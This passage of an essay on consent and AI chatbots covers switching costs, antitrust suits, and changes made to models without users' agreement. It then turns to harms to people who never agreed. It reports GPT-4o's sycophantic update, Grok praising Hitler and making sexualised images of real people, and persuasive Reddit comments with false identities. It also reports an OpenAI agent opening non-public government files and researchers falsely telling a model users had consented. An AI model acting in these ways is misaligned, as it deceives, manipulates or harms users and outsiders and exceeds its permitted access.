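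Phones can have the same effect. In August 2025, X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that built ChatGPT into Apple's devices. The plaintiffs called the deal exclusive and claimed that Apple had 65% of the American smartphone market, according to JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI has tried to end the case, but in October 2026 the plaintiffs were arguing that a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive (Koenig, 2026, *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case*). Even if it was, iPhone owners could still download another chatbot.

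### How much the alternatives differ

Ana's choice would mean little if all the chatbots gave her the same answers. The evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that each company's models had recognisable priorities, but the models did not diverge substantially on roughly three quarters of the requests, which the researchers had designed to provoke disagreement.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found strong similarities between different models' answers, even to questions with no right answer. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and compared how models responded. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers described time as a river or a weaver.

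Two models that use the same river metaphor might still have different values and disagree about the shoplifting story. The study is better evidence about slow effects on language than about values, because someone who moves to a competitor to escape a chatbot's clichés may find the same ones there. Ana probably has a real choice between a chatbot that moralises and one that doesn't, but much less choice about how chatbots write.

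Alternatives can be similar and still be acceptable. All the main companies train their models to refuse to help with bombs, and a user who wants that help can't reasonably complain about the lack of variety. It would be worse if every chatbot treated a gap in employment as a warning sign, because a letting agent who wanted a fairer assessment of an applicant could not get one by switching.

Some people may object to every AI company on the market. The Next Web (2026) reports that large majorities of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed lacked confidence that the government or the companies would manage AI responsibly, and 40% expected AI to be worse for society. Nearly half of adults use chatbots anyway. Switching from OpenAI to Google doesn't help someone who distrusts all AI companies. Her alternative is to use no chatbot, which is acceptable if she wants recipes but may not be if she needs help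 with letters in a language she reads badly.

### What it costs to leave

After a year, Ana has more to lose by leaving than she did when she signed up. Lock-in occurs when people stay with a service they would not choose now because they would lose too much by leaving.

A user who switches chatbots may lose what the old one has stored about her, such as her nut allergy, her father's birthday and the soup that went wrong. She can recover most of this. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users download their conversations, and Anthropic offers new customers a prompt that asks their old chatbot to list what it remembers about them, so they can paste the list into Claude. In Europe, the GDPR also gives people a right to receive, in machine-readable form, the data they have provided. These options work well for facts like the allergy. They are less useful for a novelist with two years of drafts and discussions,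 because a new chatbot given a summary or a very large file may miss things that the old one used regularly.

Learned habits are a smaller obstacle to switching chatbots. Ana has learned how to ask for a recipe that serves two, but she asks in ordinary English, which works on other chatbots too. Switching between spreadsheet programs is often harder.

Connected tools can make leaving much harder. If Ana's assistant reads her email, keeps her calendar and orders her groceries, she has to connect all of these again when she switches, and the new assistant may not work with her supermarket. A business that has built a product on one company's model has to test the product again before changing models. An office worker can open another chatbot in a browser instead of using Copilot, but then has to copy text back and forth.

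Of the barriers to leaving a service, emotional attachment is the hardest to reduce. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening about her divorce may find that another chatbot feels like a stranger, even if it has the same facts about her. The protests over OpenAI's GPT-4o showed that some users care about a particular model, which no export tool can transfer. If leaving would seriously harm such a user, she may have no acceptable alternative, even though another user could leave the same service in an evening.

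Leaving is only a small inconvenience for most users, but that is enough to keep people where they are. Suppose Ana would pay 50p a month to be rid of the morals in her stories, and moving to another chatbot would take an evening that she values at £20. She would need 40 months with the new one to make up for the lost evening, so she stays. Her choice is voluntary by Olsaretti's standard, because moving was an acceptable option. But the company would be wrong to conclude that she likes the morals, or even that she doesn't mind them.

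### Whether people leave

Chatbot market shares have changed a great deal, which would hardly have happened if leaving were very difficult. ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026. Over the same period, Gemini's share nearly doubled and Claude's rose from 2.3% to 9.6%. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Similarweb report that found the market was growing and becoming more fragmented at the same time.

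ChatGPT's loss of share shows that competitors can attract users, which is good evidence that ChatGPT isn't the only realistic choice, but not that people leave it. Visits to its website rose from about 5.7 billion in January 2026 to 5.9 billion in September, so it lost share because its competitors grew faster. Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* cautions that visits are not users and that Similarweb estimates them from samples and other data. Some of Gemini's growth may also have come from its place in Google's other products, and that growth would be weak evidence of what people would have chosen for themselves.

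Some users set out to leave because of a company's conduct. In 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly over political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February, Anthropic advertised Claude during the Super Bowl as ad-free, just as ChatGPT was starting to show ads to free users. A few weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store.

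These users did what Nozick hoped people would do in his society of voluntary communities, which was to leave a company whose conduct they objected to for one they preferred. People like them were free to leave. But App Store rankings reflect new downloads, and someone can download Claude and keep ChatGPT. Any departures were also too few or too brief to reduce total visits to ChatGPT's website. ChatGPT's share fell to 53.7% in April and had recovered to 56.4% by September, while Gemini's fell slightly.

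The campaign was also about the company's conduct, which people can learn about from the news. A slight bias in the chatbot's answers, which Ana might never notice, is much less likely to make anyone leave.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Competition gives users less protection if the companies agree with one another about what to offer. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, accusing them of exactly that. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. (SpaceXAI is the press's usual name for the developer of Grok.)

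Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development together for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies agree to progress more slowly than competition would require. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that development needs to slow, but call the companies' plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

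Amodei acknowledged the legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman thought the companies could begin without one. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) cites two former competition officials, Álvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Kanter, who think companies need no exemption to work together on safety. The law firm Vinson & Elkins agrees about joint testing and sharing threat information. But it considers a pact to slow innovation much harder to defend, because an agreement between rivals to produce less is close to the core of what competition law forbids.

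The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove a pact, since executives who publicly endorse the same essay may simply agree with it. No court had ruled on this by mid-November. In an earlier case, ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that the judge refused to send their claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim.

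Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to invoke arbitration against the subscribers too. If it succeeded, a user who accepted one company's contract could be barred from arguing in court that four companies had together limited her choices. In November, the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

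The lawsuit is about how fast the models improve, not which values they have. But the plaintiffs' reasoning would also apply if the companies agreed on how all their chatbots should discuss immigration. Someone who disliked the agreed approach could no longer go to a competitor for a different one, and no company could defend its approach by saying that users had alternatives.

Winning the case would not show that subscribers accepted their chatbots involuntarily. A chatbot that improves more slowly is still an acceptable source of recipes, so Ana's choice would still be voluntary under Olsaretti's standard. Under Nozick's standard, the answer would depend on whether the companies had a right to make such an agreement, which is close to what the court must decide.

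### Whose acceptance is voluntary

Ana signed up at home for a service she did not need, when she could have tried several others for free. Her acceptance was voluntary by either standard. A year later, it is probably still voluntary, unless she now relies on the chatbot in a way that makes leaving harmful rather than just tedious.

Whether Ben accepted the terms voluntarily depends on why he clicked. If he would have chosen the same chatbot anyway, he resembles the contented woman behind the electric fence, and Olsaretti would count his acceptance as voluntary even though his employer required it. If he dislikes the chatbot and clicked because he can't afford to lose his job, his acceptance was not voluntary. The same is true of a student who needs a particular chatbot to pass a course, or a tenant who can report a broken boiler only through one.

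An AI company can't tell these users apart by counting accounts, because Ben would click the same button whether he was content with the chatbot or afraid of losing his job. His employer could learn more by letting staff choose between two assistants or work without one. If Ben then kept his current chatbot, that would be much better evidence that he accepted it.

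## Cases in which the AI changed after users had agreed

Someone who freely chooses a chatbot may find a few months later that the company has changed it. Her first agreement may have covered the change, since people can agree in advance to things that vary. For example, a household that orders a weekly vegetable box agrees to whatever vegetables are in season, but not to meat. If her first agreement didn't cover the change, she might have renewed it by continuing to use the chatbot, provided she knew what had changed and had some way to refuse.

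People can also usually withdraw consent. A patient partway through physiotherapy can stop going, although she can't undo past sessions. A chatbot user usually has to leave to withdraw consent, and leaving does not bring back the old version.

### The flattering update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced it with a new version of the same model. OpenAI told users in its *Model Release Notes* that "subtle changes" would make GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

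According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and it thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers felt before the launch that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and other evidence to change the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version for everyone.

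OpenAI's contract allowed it to update the service, but users' first agreement hardly covered flattery that the company's Model Spec discourages. Using ChatGPT that weekend did not renew their consent either. OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and had put too little in the release notes. Anyone who read the notes would have expected a more efficient assistant. Users could write instructions asking for less praise, but they had to wait for OpenAI to restore the old version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user called the flattery manipulation and asked when people would be told how the model differed from day to day.

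Users' approval was part of the problem, because people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. A company that counted good ratings as consent would have concluded that many users consented to the flattering version.

OpenAI promised to announce future updates, even subtle ones, and to explain their known limitations. It has kept this promise unevenly. In March 2026 it told users about a change as small as using fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers. But it cut its models' thinking time on 10 January 2026 and listed the change in an entry dated 4 February. In the same entry, it disclosed that it had reduced one of the settings by mistake.

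### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how unhappy users were to lose it. OpenAI explained that people would no longer "have to pick depending on each task" (quoted in VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*).

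The next day Sam Altman announced that Plus subscribers could choose GPT-4o again, and that OpenAI would consider how much they used it when deciding how long to keep it. Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025) reports that free users could not switch back. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI soon restored the model to every paying customer's menu, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that he also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their work.

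Users who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI's September 2025 announcement that it might send sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. A woman talking about her mother's death could therefore start with GPT-4o and finish with GPT-5. ChatGPT would tell her which model was answering if she asked.

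On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative support people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Users had 15 days' notice, half of what OpenAI promises before raising a subscription price. Their old conversations would continue on newer models. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

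The 0.1% figure is a good reason to think that most people didn't mind the change, but it doesn't show that the users still choosing GPT-4o agreed to it. There would be 100,000 of them for every 100 million people using ChatGPT each day. If free users still could not select GPT-4o, the share was higher among people who could.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to developers, so a user with some technical skill could still talk to it outside ChatGPT. But Wu reports that the developer version that followed ChatGPT's updates became unavailable on 17 February, and that the newest fixed version dated from November 2024. Someone used to the GPT-4o of late 2025 could therefore keep only an older version.

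Anyone who subscribes to a chatbot can expect the company to replace its models from time to time, so for many users GPT-5 was the kind of change they had agreed to. That was less clearly true for a novelist who had paid specifically to write with GPT-4o. Subscribers who stayed after OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026 at least knew what had happened, unlike people who used ChatGPT during the weekend in April 2025 when an update made it excessively flattering. But the subscribers could refuse the change only by leaving, and many may have stayed because the service was still useful without GPT-4o.

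### What the protesters asked for

The removal of GPT-4o started a protest on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

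Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or having a voice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts about lost choice were not clearly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private disappointment into a protest about rights. However, the data show only that the two kinds of language tended to appear together, and complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to it. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

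Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, running to March 2026. In the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, protesters most often wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions and answer for them (46%). They also wanted it to restore GPT-4o or keep it available (42%), and to stop or reverse changes in how the model behaved, such as the rerouting of emotional conversations (21%). Only about 1% of these posts asked for compensation or similar remedies. These percentages are provisional because GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet checked its sorting of the demands against human judgement.

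In April, users had also asked OpenAI to bring back an old version, but their complaint then was that GPT-4o was too eager to please. Many of the later protesters missed its warmth, so OpenAI could not have satisfied everyone with one model. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the flattery, acknowledged that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

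Some critics think users' attachment to GPT-4o was itself a reason to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them so much that they campaign against its removal. If so, users' wish to keep GPT-4o is weaker evidence that it was good for them, just as a thumbs-up for a flattering answer is weaker evidence that the answer was good. But the company had trained the model that people became attached to, so it could hardly use their attachment as a reason to ignore them. The warning also doesn't apply to people who wanted GPT-4o for their work.

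### Grok's instructions

xAI changed Grok's political behaviour several times in 2025 by editing its instructions, which takes much less work than training a new model. In February, users discovered that Grok had been told to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and the company removed it.

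On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor its answers around the clock.

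By early July, Grok's published instructions were not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and, on 12 July, apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior". It blamed an update that had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

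xAI could not claim that users had agreed to the changes in February and May, because it said that it had not approved them itself. The instruction about politically incorrect claims is different. xAI chose it and published it, so a user who had read it and carried on could have accepted a blunter Grok, though hardly one that praised Hitler. Very few users would have looked for the file, however, and xAI did not ask them to agree to it. People who preferred June's instructions had no way to select them in the app.

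Publishing the instructions was still an improvement. In February, people had to extract them from Grok, whereas by July journalists and researchers could compare one version with the next. But they could not have predicted the posts about Hitler from the wording alone.

### Crisis Text Line

An earlier dispute involved a change in how Crisis Text Line used people's words. The American nonprofit has offered support by text message since 2013, mostly through trained volunteers. In 2018 it launched Loris, a company that sold software to help customer service staff write more sympathetic replies. On 28 January 2022, Politico reported that the nonprofit had given Loris data from its crisis conversations to help develop the software.

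Crisis Text Line replied that it had removed identifying details and disclosed the practice in its terms of service. People who texted for help received an automatic message with a link to those terms, and the organisation took continuing as agreement. It also had a stake in Loris and hoped the company's income would help pay for the crisis service.

After three days of criticism, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. It said Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. danah boyd, a technology researcher on its board, wrote that the board had concluded it was wrong to share the data.

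A person who texts a crisis line expects a counsellor, and perhaps a supervisor, to read her messages. She has no reason to expect a company to use them to improve a shop's replies about late parcels, and people who texted before 2018 could not have known about the company because it did not yet exist. Continuing to text was a poor sign of renewed consent because people were writing to get help. They could refuse only by ending the conversation, which falls far short of Simmons's condition that objecting must not have extremely harmful consequences.

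Removing names protected her privacy, and the money might have helped other people in distress. Those would be reasons to ask her permission at a calmer moment, but they don't show that she gave it.

### Whether a changing service is part of the bargain

AI companies can reply that users accept constant change when they sign up, and that nobody could run a safe chatbot any other way. OpenAI did not ask users before it withdrew the flattering update, and it would have been unreasonable to let the model keep urging people to act on impulse for 30 days while they considered their options. It would have been equally unreasonable for xAI to wait for users' consent before stopping Grok from praising Hitler. A user who agrees to a service that the company will keep repairing has given meaningful consent, and she would probably be angry if the repairs stopped.

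This is a good defence of urgent corrections, but a weaker one of the changes that made them necessary. OpenAI launched the April update to give GPT-4o a more appealing personality, and could safely have waited a week and told people more.

Safety was also not OpenAI's main public reason for removing GPT-4o. In August 2025 the company said it wanted to spare people from having to choose a model, and in January 2026 it said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Safety may have played some part, since OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as an advantage of GPT-5. But it let paying customers use GPT-4o for six more months, which suggests that it did not consider the model too dangerous to keep for a while.

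Consent to a changing service also has limits. The vegetable box subscriber knows roughly what can arrive because the seller calls it a vegetable box. A company could set similar limits by stating which parts of its chatbot's behaviour it may change freely and which it will change only after asking users, except in an emergency.

### Notice, a choice of versions and the right to withdraw

A notice gives users a chance to know that something has changed only if the company can describe the change. In August 2024, OpenAI told users that it would like to explain exactly how an updated GPT-4o differed, but that how to measure and describe such differences was still a research problem. But many users would have noticed the flattery at once if OpenAI had shown them the old and new answers to someone about to quit her job on a whim.

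If the old and new versions are both available for a while, people can compare them and finish work they have started. OpenAI has moved in this direction. It kept GPT-5 available to paying customers for at least three months after GPT-5.1 arrived, as 9to5Mac reported, and in May 2026 it gave users of two other old models 30 and 90 days' notice. Choosing the new model while the old one is still available is also much better evidence of consent than continued use after the old one has gone.

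The company can't offer this choice indefinitely. Every old model needs computers and staff, and some have faults the company should not leave in place. It could still withdraw a dangerous version immediately and let people choose among the others. Some protesters wanted OpenAI to release GPT-4o so that they could run it themselves, which would reduce the company's costs but prevent the company from correcting the model later.

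A right to withdraw would let a user who rejects a change leave with her conversations and a refund for the rest of her subscription. For personal data, the GDPR goes further and requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, although withdrawal does not make earlier uses unlawful. Crisis Text Line let people delete their conversations by texting the word "LOOFAH", but deleting a conversation doesn't remove what software has already learned from it. A person who first heard about Loris from a newspaper in 2022 could stop further use of her messages, but Loris might already have used them to train its product.

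## Cases in which AI affected people who never agreed

Crisis Text Line sent people a link to its terms, but AI systems also affect people who received no terms or who agreed to something different. Users can't consent for these people, who depend on whatever protection courts, regulators or the company itself provide. In five recent cases, the response ranged from a ban with fines of up to €35 million to a formal warning for one researcher.

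### Grok's pictures of real people

In late 2025, people on X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, Grok could make sexualised pictures of celebrities, politicians and reportedly children from ordinary photos that people had posted online. Grok posted the results on X (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*).

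The users who typed these requests had accepted X's terms. Some of the women presumably had X accounts too, but a woman who accepts the terms to share her holiday photographs has not agreed to let a stranger undress her in them. Women without accounts could also appear because a friend had posted a picture of them.

xAI had chosen to let Grok edit photographs of real people. It also offered a "spicy mode" for explicit content, which UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* identifies as the feature that regulators objected to. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. She concludes that the company removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

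xAI's motives are hard to prove from outside, but it was able to add safeguards quickly. In January, it blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes such as bikinis, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. It could presumably have done this before releasing the feature.

Estimates of the scale vary. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or more than 11,000 an hour, and that about 23,000 of them showed children. Vergnolle presents the 23,000 as a minimum, but the group extrapolated it from a sample of 20,000 images. The group also didn't examine the requests, so the 3 million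 may include images of invented people and of adults who had asked for pictures of themselves. The missing requests don't create the same doubt about consent for the images of children, because no child could validly consent.

X first responded with a statement, reported in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X can fairly punish a user who asks for such a picture, but its rules for users don't explain why Grok made it, just as OpenAI's terms did not settle whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT responsibly in the Raine case.

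According to *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026), authorities in at least eight countries had acted against X or xAI by late January. Malaysia and Indonesia restricted access to Grok, and Malaysia restored it after X added safeguards. In India, X blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted over 600 accounts after a government warning. Canada's privacy commissioner began examining whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal data in this way, the most direct official inquiry into what the people in the pictures had agreed to.

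Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January. By October it had gathered extensive evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the Online Safety Act. Ofcom said gaps in the Act prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. A woman's protection under the Act therefore depended partly on which version of Grok someone had used to digitally undress her. Ofcom did persuade the company to restrict the standalone service too.

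The restrictions did not always work. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters found Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the service.

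The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle found that X had not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of its three annual reports. The investigation was still open in early December.

### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. That consent must be explicit and meet the GDPR's conditions, and the user's acceptance of terms cannot replace it. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material, for which the depicted person's consent is no defence.

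A company breaks the rule on intimate pictures if it offers a system meant to make them without consent. It can also break the rule with a general-purpose image generator if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by trying to make such a picture. The company therefore can't excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the user's promise not to misuse the system. But it would not be liable merely because a user rebuilt the system to get around good safeguards.

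The ban covers only pictures that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it would generally not cover a realistic picture of Carla in a bikini. It also wouldn't cover the picture of her drunk at work that her former boyfriend wanted. Many of the Grok images that caused the scandal may fall outside it for the same reason. The company still decides whether its model will make such pictures, subject to other laws.

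Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever limit applies, and individuals can complain or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A fine does not compensate the woman in the picture, but under the regulation she can still use national laws that protect her image, privacy and dignity.

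NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU. It was too early to judge the ban after one day, but the people who run such websites may be harder to find than xAI.

### Meetings recorded by someone else's assistant

Otter sells an AI assistant that joins video calls, records them and writes transcripts. The host of a meeting turns such a tool on, and whether the other people see a notice depends on the settings. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* adds that on some systems only the host or subscriber can manage the assistant.

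Otter, an AI meeting assistant, has an agreement with its customer, but not necessarily with everyone the customer talks to. Its privacy policy makes customers responsible for getting consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to Mondaq's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit*.

The lawsuit *Brewer v. Otter.ai* began in August 2025. It now has seven plaintiffs from California, Illinois and Washington, who say Otter's assistant recorded conversations with doctors, financial advisers and colleagues. The allegation that matters most to the case is that Otter kept the recordings and used them to train its own speech recognition models.

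On 13 August 2026, a federal judge in California allowed claims against Otter to proceed under the federal wiretap law, California's privacy law and Illinois's biometric privacy law. According to National Law Review's *Invited Participant or Third-Party Eavesdropper?*, Otter had argued that its assistant was an invited participant, working as the host's own recording tool. An earlier court had accepted a similar argument from a company that recorded conversations only for its client, but the judge rejected it here because Otter allegedly used the recordings for its own benefit.

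A federal court reasoned similarly in 2025 about ConverseNow, whose AI answers telephone orders for Domino's. A customer had given the system her order and payment details. Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) reports that the court would not treat ConverseNow as a mere extension of Domino's, because ConverseNow allegedly used callers' data to improve its own services. But Holland & Knight (2026) caution that early rulings on AI and privacy have been mixed.

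Claiming a remedy can also be awkward, because plaintiffs in the Otter case had to reveal something about the conversations they wanted to protect to keep their ordinary privacy claims from being dismissed. The judge dismissed those claims for all but one plaintiff, who had described a call with a medical professional about "deeply personal" information. Two others had only called their conversations private or sensitive.

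Illinois law offers an easier route to compensation. A company must get a person's written consent before it collects her voiceprint, a record of the features that identify her voice, and Otter's customer can't give that consent for her. If the company collects her voiceprint without it, she can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if they are greater (Braswell, 2026, *AI-Powered Call Transcription Tools Present Class Action BIPA Risk*).

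The federal claim may be harder to win, because US federal law usually allows a recording if one participant agrees. National Law Review's *When AI Takes Notes* stresses that the judge decided only that the claims could continue, not that Otter had broken any law.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to see how persuasive the comments were.

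The experiment compared three kinds of comment. Some responded only to the post. Others were tailored to the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from the poster's earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In some comments the AI claimed a false identity, for example as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

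Members had accepted Reddit's terms, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, so members had good reason to expect a human opponent. The researchers nevertheless told the model that studied people's posts that the users had given informed consent, and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. The model had no way to check this, so the false claim could have weakened a safeguard that its developer had built in.

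In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI's comments won deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. They never published a peer-reviewed version, so the figure is weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was. It still suggests that the comments changed the minds of some people who were mistaken about who had written them.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it had ended, and the moderators told members in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. At first it defended publishing the results, arguing that they were important and the risks small. The researchers later decided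 not to publish them. Reddit banned their accounts and threatened legal action.

None of this gave the members a remedy of their own. Switzerland's main law on research with people deals with diseases and the workings of the human body, so it probably didn't cover this experiment. A member who had discussed a sexual assault with a supposed survivor could still complain to the university.

### Job applicants and Workday

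Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its software discriminated against people like him.

The employers chose Workday's software and accepted its contract. Applicants may have had to open an account or accept a privacy notice, but they did so because they wanted a job. Workday chose how to design the system and each employer chose how much of the screening to leave to it, and both choices mattered to the applicants.

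In July 2024, the judge allowed Mobley to sue Workday as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and recommending candidates. She saw no good reason to protect applicants from discrimination by a person but not by software. The ruling lets applicants sue the company that built the system, even though they have no contract with that company and did not choose it.

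In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The judge did not decide whether the software had discriminated. Workday denies that it did, and says employers remain in control of hiring.

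Age discrimination law lets these applicants challenge a system that disproportionately disadvantages older people, even if they can't prove that anyone intended it. But they need evidence of how the software treated many applicants, and one person's rejection emails can't provide that. The lawsuit may let them obtain it from Workday.

The EU, by contrast, regulates such systems before anyone sues. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists employment among the high-risk uses of AI, for which companies have extra duties. But the regulation that introduced the ban on intimate pictures also postponed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until then, a European applicant in Mobley's position will have to rely on existing discrimination and data protection law.

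### An AI agent on a government portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. An agent is an AI model that can take a series of actions by itself, such as visiting websites and opening documents. The agent acted directly on an outsider's files, much as an assistant would if it deleted Carla's photographs from her cousin's shared folder.

OpenAI's terms, whoever had accepted them, could not authorise the agent's access to the government's files, because only the government could permit that. Even if the portal was badly protected, that did not give the agent a right to read the files. The relevant choices were how much freedom the agent had online and how reliably OpenAI had made it respect limits on access.

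The government can secure the portal, demand an explanation and ask the police to investigate. But laws against hacking usually depend on a person's intent, so they are hard to apply if nobody told the agent to open the files. People whose personal details are in such files are in a weaker position, since they may never hear that an AI has read them. Australia's privacy law requires the organisations it covers to tell people about unauthorised access only if it is likely to cause them serious harm.

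### Comparing the remedies

The outsiders in these cases had very different chances of getting a remedy:

| Case | Who can act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
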